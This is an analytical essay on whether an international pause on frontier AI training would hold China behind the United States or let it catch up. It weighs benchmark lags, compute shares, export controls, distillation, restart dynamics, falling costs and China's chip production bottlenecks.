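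Zhipu unveiled GLM-5.3 in August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 also scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, where UK AISI and CAISI had measured 32 for K3 and 24 for GLM-5.2. Different testers can get quite different scores on the same benchmark, but if these are comparable, the cyber capability of Chinese models improved a great deal in two months.

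Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that a handful of companies build frontier models in the United States, while dozens build competitive ones in China. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Having many developers makes China less dependent on one company's success, but it also spreads scarce compute over many training efforts, which is a disadvantage if the frontier requires very large ones.

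### Who has the compute

The United States has far more AI compute than China, but nobody knows either country's exact share. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States would keep an advantage in the number and quality of its chips. The prediction about chips has been more accurate than the one about models.

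Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from 14 May 2026, cites an analysis of company roadmaps which suggests that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures compare one year's output from two companies, so they don't measure China's national share. They exclude chips already in use, Google's and Amazon's own chips, and China's other designers, imports and rented capacity. The paper also cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, which would give China about 8 per cent of the two countries' combined total. China's share would be higher under looser controls, but smuggling and the use of data centers abroad make it hard to say by how much.

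Gaps in compute spending between companies are similarly large. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. This comparison exaggerates the national gap because Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer than those two.

Chinese executives complain openly of the chip shortage. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge", and reports that leaders of top labs worry about falling further behind. The head of development for Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years at "20% or less", according to TheWhiteBox, a technology newsletter. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports a more confident prediction from Zhipu's founder,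 who told Elon Musk in June that China would match Anthropic's top model within the year. Commercial interests may shape these statements, since companies that want to import chips have a reason to stress the shortage and a founder promoting a new model has a reason to play it down. But the executives' complaints are consistent with the spending figures, and I would be surprised if they were mainly tactical.

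Anthropic's paper *2028* goes further than these estimates. It puts American frontier models at least several months ahead and says the compute gap appears to be widening. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed loopholes in export controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. Otherwise, it expects Chinese labs to catch up or even overtake. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and the measures it recommends would weaken their developers. Its estimate of the present gap agrees with those of Epoch AI and CAISI. Its forecast is less well supported, because it assumes that Chinese labs cannot make up for scarce chips with better methods and was published two months before K3 appeared.

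### Evidence that the gap is narrowing

The Decoder reports that UK AISI estimated open models were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025, and later lowered its estimate to four to seven months. The midpoint fell by two and a half months in at most a year and a half, or about 0.15 months per month.

Part of this narrowing comes from measuring the gap in months. In Epoch AI's data, the leading Chinese models barely advanced in late 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3 in July, its Qwen3-Max 145.3 in September and DeepSeek V3.2 144.6 in December. The best American score meanwhile rose from 147.4 to 154.0, so the gap grew from about two points to almost nine. In 2026 the average gap between open-weight and closed models was eight points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag in months had shrunk, but the capability gap was about as large as at the end of 2025, allowing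 for error ranges of several points. Mowshowitz wrote of K3 that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month of lag represents a larger difference in capability.

### Evidence that American progress is speeding up

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 of its models. They did this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

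This does not mean that capability is improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and carry out tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions two reasons to doubt the measurement, the small test sample and a change in how the models divide text into units, though he thinks the acceleration is probably real.

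The cause of the fall in loss is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once, around March 2026. If so, much of the fall is a one-off recovery, and the pace should slow. The other explanation is that AI models now do much of the research. METR (2026) cites self-reported gains in researchers' productivity of around four times at Anthropic and around two times in a separate study, but warns that both figures should be treated with great caution. In METR's latest evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

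Broader capability scores show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, but only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's may be the result of the same change in training methods arriving later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that the data fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

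Faster American progress widens the gap only if Chinese labs do not speed up equally. Chinese labs can also use AI for research, and *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists help from American models among the sources of Chinese capability. But Chinese labs cannot use the models that American labs keep for internal use, and they have fewer chips for running research agents. The Americans would also benefit if pretraining again became a source of gains, since Mowshowitz thought K3 was furthest behind in pretraining.

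A lag measured in months would show such a change late. Suppose China was seven months behind in February 2026, when American labs doubled their speed and Chinese labs did not. Chinese developers would spend the next seven months matching models from before the acceleration, so the lag would stay at seven months until September. It would then grow by half a month every month. The short lags of the summer are therefore compatible with a capability gap that was already widening. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, which fits this pattern but is too little to confirm it. If the lag grew at that rate for two years from seven months, it would reach 19, and a freeze would spare China the 12-month increase. If the earlier narrowing continued instead, the same freeze would stop China from closing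 more than three months of the lag.

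## Whether a pause would hold China behind or let it catch up

A pause would probably let Chinese developers catch up with the best released American models if it lasted more than about a year and let them keep training up to an agreed ceiling. American companies could regain their lead once training resumed, because they would still have far more chips. If the pause instead held every developer at the level of its own best model, China would stay behind throughout. People who disagree about whether China would catch up are often assuming different terms.

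### The freeze argument

One argument that a pause would hold China behind is that governments would find it hard to cap AI capabilities below those of the best American model, because customers already depend on that model. American companies would therefore keep everything they had built, and China would enter the pause roughly seven months behind.

A ceiling at the American level would let Chinese companies keep training until they reached it, while American companies already there would have to stop. The gap would last only if the agreement also forbade catching up, for instance by holding each company to the level it had reached on the day of signing. Beijing would have an obvious reason to refuse a rule that kept Chinese companies behind.

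American companies also hold back models stronger than the ones they sell, and they have more chips to run them on. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, puts American compute at about nine times China's. He argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could deploy something like nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. He adds that if China put half its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for deployment. (If China's total is 1 unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5. If three American labs each matched China, the ratio would be 15 to one.) The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage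 at ten to one, while RAND in 2025 put the American share of compute at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12, or about six to one.

The American advantage in chips would matter more during a halt, when companies could compete only by running models they already had. New chips are improving faster at running models than at computing in general. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for compute. But the United States would have more chips even without a halt, so the imbalance counts as a cost of the halt only if the halt widens it, for example by moving a larger share of American than of Chinese chips from research to inference. An agreement could require companies to declare unreleased models and count them towards the ceiling, though inspectors would have to find them first.

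The freeze argument also depends on export controls working, and until recently they had large gaps. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese developers also rented chips abroad, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

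The American rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, already seems to be having an effect. Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell processors in an Indonesian data center, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which unnamed people familiar with Moonshot's plans say the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If they are right, this premise is stronger in December 2026 than it was in the summer. Beijing could still ask Washington to relax the controls in return for signing.

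### The restart effect

The remaining premise is the restart effect. If the United States still has many more chips when the pause ends, its companies can immediately run more experiments and larger training runs, and so pull ahead again. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, describes compute as part of a self-reinforcing cycle, in which better models and more experiments lead to further advances, and expects this cycle to widen the gap. Anthropic similarly calls algorithmic improvements a multiplier of compute rather than a substitute for it.

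Research speed grows more slowly than the number of chips, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. Each month, the Chinese lab on its own would make a little over half a month of American progress, so the gap would grow by nearly half a month.

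Three years of this would have added about 17 months to China's lag. The lag has grown nowhere near that much since 2023, so something has been offsetting the American advantage. The most plausible explanation is that followers learn from the leader and have more to learn when the gap is large.

The following example combines the two effects. It assumes that American labs do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones and that learning from the leader closes a fifteenth of the remaining gap each month, a rate chosen to keep the gap at seven months in normal times. A two-year halt then begins, with a ceiling at the American level. The Chinese lab reaches the ceiling after nine or ten months, and both sides wait for the halt to end. The table gives the gap after training resumes, in months of American progress.

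| Months after training resumes | Gap if China can still learn from American models and research | Gap if it no longer can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 24 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 16.8 |

In the middle column, China's lag slowly returns to seven months, so China gets more than a year at parity and a few years with a smaller lag than usual, but no permanent gain. In the right-hand column, the old gap is back after 15 months and keeps growing. The restart effect can therefore be real, but it leaves China lastingly worse off than before the halt only if something else, such as better security at American labs, has changed in the meantime.

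The lead could also return faster than this. If a pause still allows small experiments and theoretical work, companies will collect ideas they cannot yet use in a large training run, and American companies will probably collect more of them than Chinese ones. After a restart, they could apply these ideas all at once, much as OpenAI did in early 2026, according to the LessWrong user gw, when saved-up research produced sudden gains in pretraining.

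Critics of the restart argument say national totals are the wrong measure. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues that China needs only to concentrate enough compute in one lab to match the Americans. According to the paper, China has enough chips to match a training run on about 100,000 processors, the size of xAI's cluster in Memphis, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000. Parrack lists the pooling of Chinese compute among the objections to his own argument. If four American labs share nine units of compute equally and China puts its one unit into a single lab, each American lab has 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese lab but, by the square-root rule, does research only 1.5 times as fast.

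But to pool chips, Beijing would have to take them from rival companies and the services they run, and one lab would try fewer independent approaches than several would. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of processors by 2030 if present trends continue, which China would find much harder to match. China's domestic data centers are still small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the AI capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

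Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* disputes the broader belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier innovation. I think the evidence supports a weaker version of the restart argument, in which American companies would probably pull ahead again after a short halt, but probably not much further than they are now.

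### How followers catch up

According to the catch-up argument, a follower gains on a leader that stops advancing because knowledge spreads and a known result is easier to reproduce than to discover. During a training halt, the leader can still improve its products and serve its models more cheaply, but it cannot reach new levels of capability. The follower can still learn through every channel it has used so far.

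Distillation is the best-documented channel. Developers send questions to a strong model, discard the bad answers and train another model on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further and published the work in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

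The method saves compute because the student's developers need to get each difficult answer only once and can use it many times, as a former Alibaba engineer explained to Reuters. Its use has since grown greatly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

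People close to the industry disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to The News International, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that their lag of roughly three to six months would grow to nine months if they lost distillation entirely. This suggests that distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months, a large part of the gap, but that the company would remain within a year of the frontier without it. The estimate is an internal guess reported secondhand, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

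American companies have been making distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an Anthropic measure that stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. One source told Reuters that such safeguards had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. Moonshot has found a way around some of the safeguards. It reportedly switched to distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

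A halt would make distillation more valuable at first, because Chinese developers would have more time to extract what they needed from a teacher model before it became obsolete. That value would fall as the student model approached the teacher's level. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others. Outsiders also cannot distil unreleased models, so if American companies kept using stronger models internally during a halt, distillation would move China towards the best released model but not beyond it.

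Research that has already been published would remain available during a pause. A halt on large training runs would leave Chinese labs free to apply existing methods and to test new ones on smaller models. It would reduce the number of new published findings only if it also restricted research, or if companies held back ideas to use after the restart. American labs already keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so labs trying to catch up have to obtain those in other ways.

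One way for Chinese labs to catch up is to hire people who know how American labs train their models. An experienced researcher can tell a new employer which approaches failed, which may save more compute than knowing which one worked. A pause might make this hiring easier, since American labs would need fewer people to train new models and some would look for other jobs. It might equally make hiring harder, if governments treated frontier labs' secrets as a national security concern and restricted where their staff could work.

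Chinese developers can also reverse-engineer finished models. A model's speed, price and characteristic errors give clues to its size and design, and engineers can examine the parameters of an open-weight model directly. These clues become more useful when the model stays the same for years. Stealing a closed model's weights would give China the model without any training, and running it might not violate a halt, since that would only be inference. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can steal weights or copy secrets, and notes that frontier labs are not on course to protect themselves against a state. He regards this as a reason for the United States to slow down and improve its security. If the Americans used a pause for that purpose, China would lose one of its best routes back to the frontier after the restart.

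### How long China has taken to match a new capability

Reasoning models are the clearest example of the lag between American and Chinese models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable results on many mathematics and programming tests. Moonshot's K2 Thinking trailed OpenAI's o3 by nearly seven months.

These figures measure the time between public releases. OpenAI had been working on o1 before releasing it, so the lag in research was longer than four months. DeepSeek could see from o1 that the approach worked and which test scores it improved, and this information is a large part of what a follower gains from a leader.

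Capabilities keep spreading after the first Chinese lab reaches them. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. China can also catch up in bursts. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the performance gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The drop followed the release of one strong model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

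All this happened while the frontier was moving. If it stopped, Chinese labs would close a lag of four to nine months in about that time, or somewhat longer because they would have less left to copy as they caught up. The chip rule of November 2026 could slow them considerably, but even at half their earlier speed, most would catch up within about a year and a half. A pause of several years that capped AI at the level of today's released models would therefore be unlikely to keep China below the cap.

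### What the thirteenfold fall in price means

Once an AI model achieves a capability, the cost of using that capability falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's data on the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest when a score was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

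These prices are for inference, so they don't mean that China could train a model equal to today's best for a thirteenth of the cost in a year's time. Inference prices can fall while training gets more expensive. OpenAI had to train Luna before it could sell answers so cheaply. Developers often spend extra compute on training a small model, partly by distilling a larger one, so that it will cost less to run. They also serve models more cheaply by processing many users' requests together or calculating at lower precision, which does little to reduce the cost of a training run. Prices also include profit, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition removes it.

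Other ways of measuring the price give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices and found that the quality-adjusted price of inference fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produce much more text per task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the decline, ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

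In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a model of a given capability falls roughly fourfold a year. He was arguing that DeepSeek's cheap models fitted this existing trend, since they were about as good as American models from six months to a year earlier. He added that companies spend the savings on training better models, so total spending on the frontier keeps rising. Under a pause, companies could no longer use the savings that way, and the cost of reaching the ceiling would fall.

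If the number of chips needed for a given training run fell fourfold a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 25,000 after one year, 6,250 after two and about 750 after three and a half, which is close to the threshold in the November rule on remote access. If it fell 13-fold a year, the run would shrink to that size in less than two years. Export controls are therefore much better at keeping China from the frontier while it is advancing than when a pause holds it in place.

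But costs would not keep falling automatically. Much of the decline comes from research at frontier labs and from newer chips. A pause that capped research compute would slow that research, and export controls already keep the newest chips from China. Falling costs also benefit American companies. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat to frontier developers than they seem, because those developers' own models are getting cheaper to run as well. During a halt, cheaper training would help China more, because only China would still be training frontier models. Cheaper inference would help both countries, but the one with more chips would benefit more.

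### Which terms decide the outcome

The position of the ceiling matters less than whether followers may train up to it.

| Rule during the halt | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Each company stays at the level of its own best model | The gap stays about the same until the halt ends |
| Ceiling at the best released American model, with training below it allowed | China catches up with released models, but unreleased American models keep their lead if companies may use them |
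| Ceiling at the best unreleased American model, with training below it allowed | China can close the whole gap, but has further to go and cannot distil a model it cannot reach |
| Ceiling well above all existing models | Both sides continue as before, and the gap closes only after the Americans reach the ceiling and stop |

If research on algorithms continued during a pause, it would affect China in two opposite ways. It would lower the cost of training models up to the ceiling, so Chinese labs would get there sooner. After that, further research would add to the ideas American labs could use when the pause ended, and those labs could test more of them because they have more compute. The second effect would matter more to a government that expected the pause to end soon, and the first to one that expected it to last many years.

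The restart effect also becomes less reliable as the pause gets longer. After one year, China would probably have closed most or all of the gap to released models, but the American advantage in chips would have changed little. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will still be trying to catch up in 2027 and 2028. American companies would therefore have good prospects of pulling ahead again. After ten years, their advantage in chips might be gone. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he considered that too late to matter because he expected the decisive period to fall between 2026 and 2030. A long pause would delay that period, so China's progress in chips would matter.

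A one-year pause would therefore end much as the freeze argument predicts. China would be near parity for a while, then return to roughly its old position. A ten-year pause would favour China much more. Whether either pause would be better for China than no agreement depends on how the gap would have changed without one.

### If only American companies slow down

Pacing by American companies alone would not limit how far Chinese labs could go. In the example above, if only the American companies stopped, Chinese labs would reach parity after nine or ten months and keep going, whereas a halt that bound both countries would stop them at parity.

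Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that Amodei's September proposal endangers both of the ways Leavy sees to win the AI race, which are providing the open-weight models on which everyone else builds and reaching superintelligence first. Amodei had tried to answer the worry about superintelligence in advance. His condition, as described in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. He had told ChinaTalk a year and a half earlier that if export controls gave the United States a two-year lead, it might spend six months of that on safety and still be ahead.

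A lead of about seven months leaves much less room to slow down. If American labs worked at half speed for a year while Chinese labs kept their present pace, the Americans would make six months of progress and the Chinese twelve, cutting the lead to one month. But Chinese labs would have less to copy as they got closer, so under the assumptions in the earlier example the lead would fall only to about three months. That would still help China substantially.

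The measures under discussion are far smaller. Lifland estimates that if labs applied Anthropic's 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require could use up more than half of the American lead if Chinese labs made no similar change.

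Parrack argues that even this would not be dangerous for the United States. He thinks the advantage that matters is in chips, which pacing leaves intact. An American lab could match Chinese research with a fraction of its compute, or move ahead by devoting twice as much compute to research as China does, and in either case use the rest for safety, security and deployment. He also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. His argument is weakest on timing, because if a small lead in capability became decisive before the advantage in chips had any effect, American companies would have given up the lead that mattered.

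A slowdown by the United States alone is clearly better for China than a halt that binds both countries. China could narrow the gap without giving up any of its own training. It would also have less reason to sign an agreement while the Americans were already slowing down, although under Amodei's condition they would speed up again once their lead was nearly gone.

But the same American policy includes tighter export controls and a campaign against distillation, and so far these have slowed China more than pacing has slowed the United States. Moonshot could lose six months or more between major models, while Anthropic has committed to delays of a few weeks.

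## Making AI chips in China while training is halted

A halt on training would not by itself stop either country from making or buying AI chips. Chinese companies could keep adding chips, using them to run existing models during the halt and to train new ones afterwards. But China would catch up in compute only if its stock of chips grew by a larger percentage than the American stock, and lately it has grown by a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put the Chinese share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips, and found that it had fallen over time. That trend would reverse only if Chinese factories got past several bottlenecks before the halt ended, or if American companies bought far fewer chips.

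### Chip design

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with fast memory that feeds them data. Huawei's current model, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, is designed for processing a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has two and a half times the memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and logic), which matters more for generating the answer.

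According to Epoch AI, the 950DT does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at lower precision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the gap between the two countries' best chips at about five times, and *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate testimony on behalf of Anthropic, puts it at about four. These figures use different dates and measures, but Epoch AI and the Council both expect a gap of about seventeen times by 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

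Huawei has brought its AI chip schedule forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will launch the 960DT, the training version, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) says the training version is three quarters early. Even so, Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, before the Ascend 970 in late 2028.

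Huawei's Chinese rivals are further behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* describes Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E as broadly comparable to the H20, the slower chip Nvidia designed for China, but with less than a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth. Baidu planned to launch two chips of its own, in 2026 and 2027.

### Fabrication without extreme-ultraviolet machines

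SMIC makes most of the logic dies that Chinese designers can still get. Chip factories print circuits on silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project the pattern with light. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export rules bar their sale to China. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower and more expensive.

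SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030, because both manufacturers will keep improving. It also thinks China's effort to build its own EUV machine probably won't succeed until after 2030. A domestic machine would come too late for a two-year halt and would probably help little during a five-year one, because a factory needs time to install a new kind of machine and get good results from it.

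The number of wafers is less of a problem than their quality. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000. Huawei is also building its own factories, partly because it lost an earlier source. In 2024 it bought roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through a shell company, and SemiAnalysis expected the resulting stock of dies to run out by mid-2026.

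Other customers compete for the same production lines. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that SMIC would have to rebalance its commitments to several important customers, including makers of smartphone chips, before it could give a larger share to Cambricon, another AI chip designer.

### Yield and production time

Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an illustration from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70 per cent, while an 800-square-millimetre AI die with the same density of defects would have a yield of 12 per cent.

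This probably explains why the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while its predecessor, the 910C, had two of about 665. In Epoch AI's illustration, the smaller die would have a yield of about 35 per cent and the larger one 18 per cent. Huawei gave up some performance per chip to get more working chips from each wafer.

SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC. A factory that expanded production on the day a two-year halt began would produce only about 16 months of extra chips before the halt ended. Both yield and speed should improve with practice, but SMIC's disadvantage in lithography will remain.

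### Memory, the main bottleneck until about 2028

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei depends on that stockpile for part of this year's production. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but only 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 will use what remains of the stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory. The other 750,000 will be 950PRs, which probably use slower, more plentiful memory.

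CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is expanding quickly. According to SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI, the number of wafers it devotes to HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Together with better yields, this would reduce Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. From then on, Huawei's weak logic chips would increasingly limit how much compute it could produce.

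Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic. It puts China one generation behind in HBM, while Epoch AI thinks the lag is two. In Futurum's account, CXMT ships an equivalent of the 2024 standard in 2026 and plans the next one for 2027. If Futurum is right, memory could stop being the main bottleneck before 2028, but Huawei would reach the limits of its logic chips sooner.

The global memory shortage affects both countries. Nvidia, which uses about half the world's HBM, is considering cutting the memory in its future Rubin Ultra chip from a planned 1,000 or so gigabytes to as little as 192. The shortage makes smuggled memory more expensive for China. It probably also makes CXMT's expansion in HBM more costly, because CXMT could otherwise use those wafers to make ordinary memory, which sells at high prices. Only about 9 per cent of CXMT's wafer capacity goes to HBM in 2026.

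### Packaging

Packaging joins dies and memory into a finished chip. China is relatively strong at it because foreign companies have outsourced this work to Chinese firms for decades. Huawei depends heavily on packaging because it plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package. Each added component creates another chance of failure, and if the package fails, all the dies and memory in it are wasted.

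After that, Huawei intends to stack logic dies on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei is testing it in its 2026 phone chip, where it increased transistor density by 54 per cent. China can still import most of the machines needed to bond two layers, but US controls cover some of the machines needed for taller stacks. The first AI chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic on a much denser process. LogicFolding could therefore matter in the last years of a five-year halt, but not in a two-year one.

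### Software and large clusters

Huawei's CANN, the software for programming its chips, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a run. AsiaOne reports that the Ascend platform had 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, a small number for a platform meant to compete with Nvidia's.

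Progress since then is hard to judge. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as the company says it did. Software improves when demanding customers expose its faults, so a training halt would slow CANN's progress at training large models, though Chinese companies would still have strong reasons to improve it for running them.

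Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. By September it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers. Its newest system, due at the end of 2026, joins up to 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot achieve this with so many chips, so its system's performance depends on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

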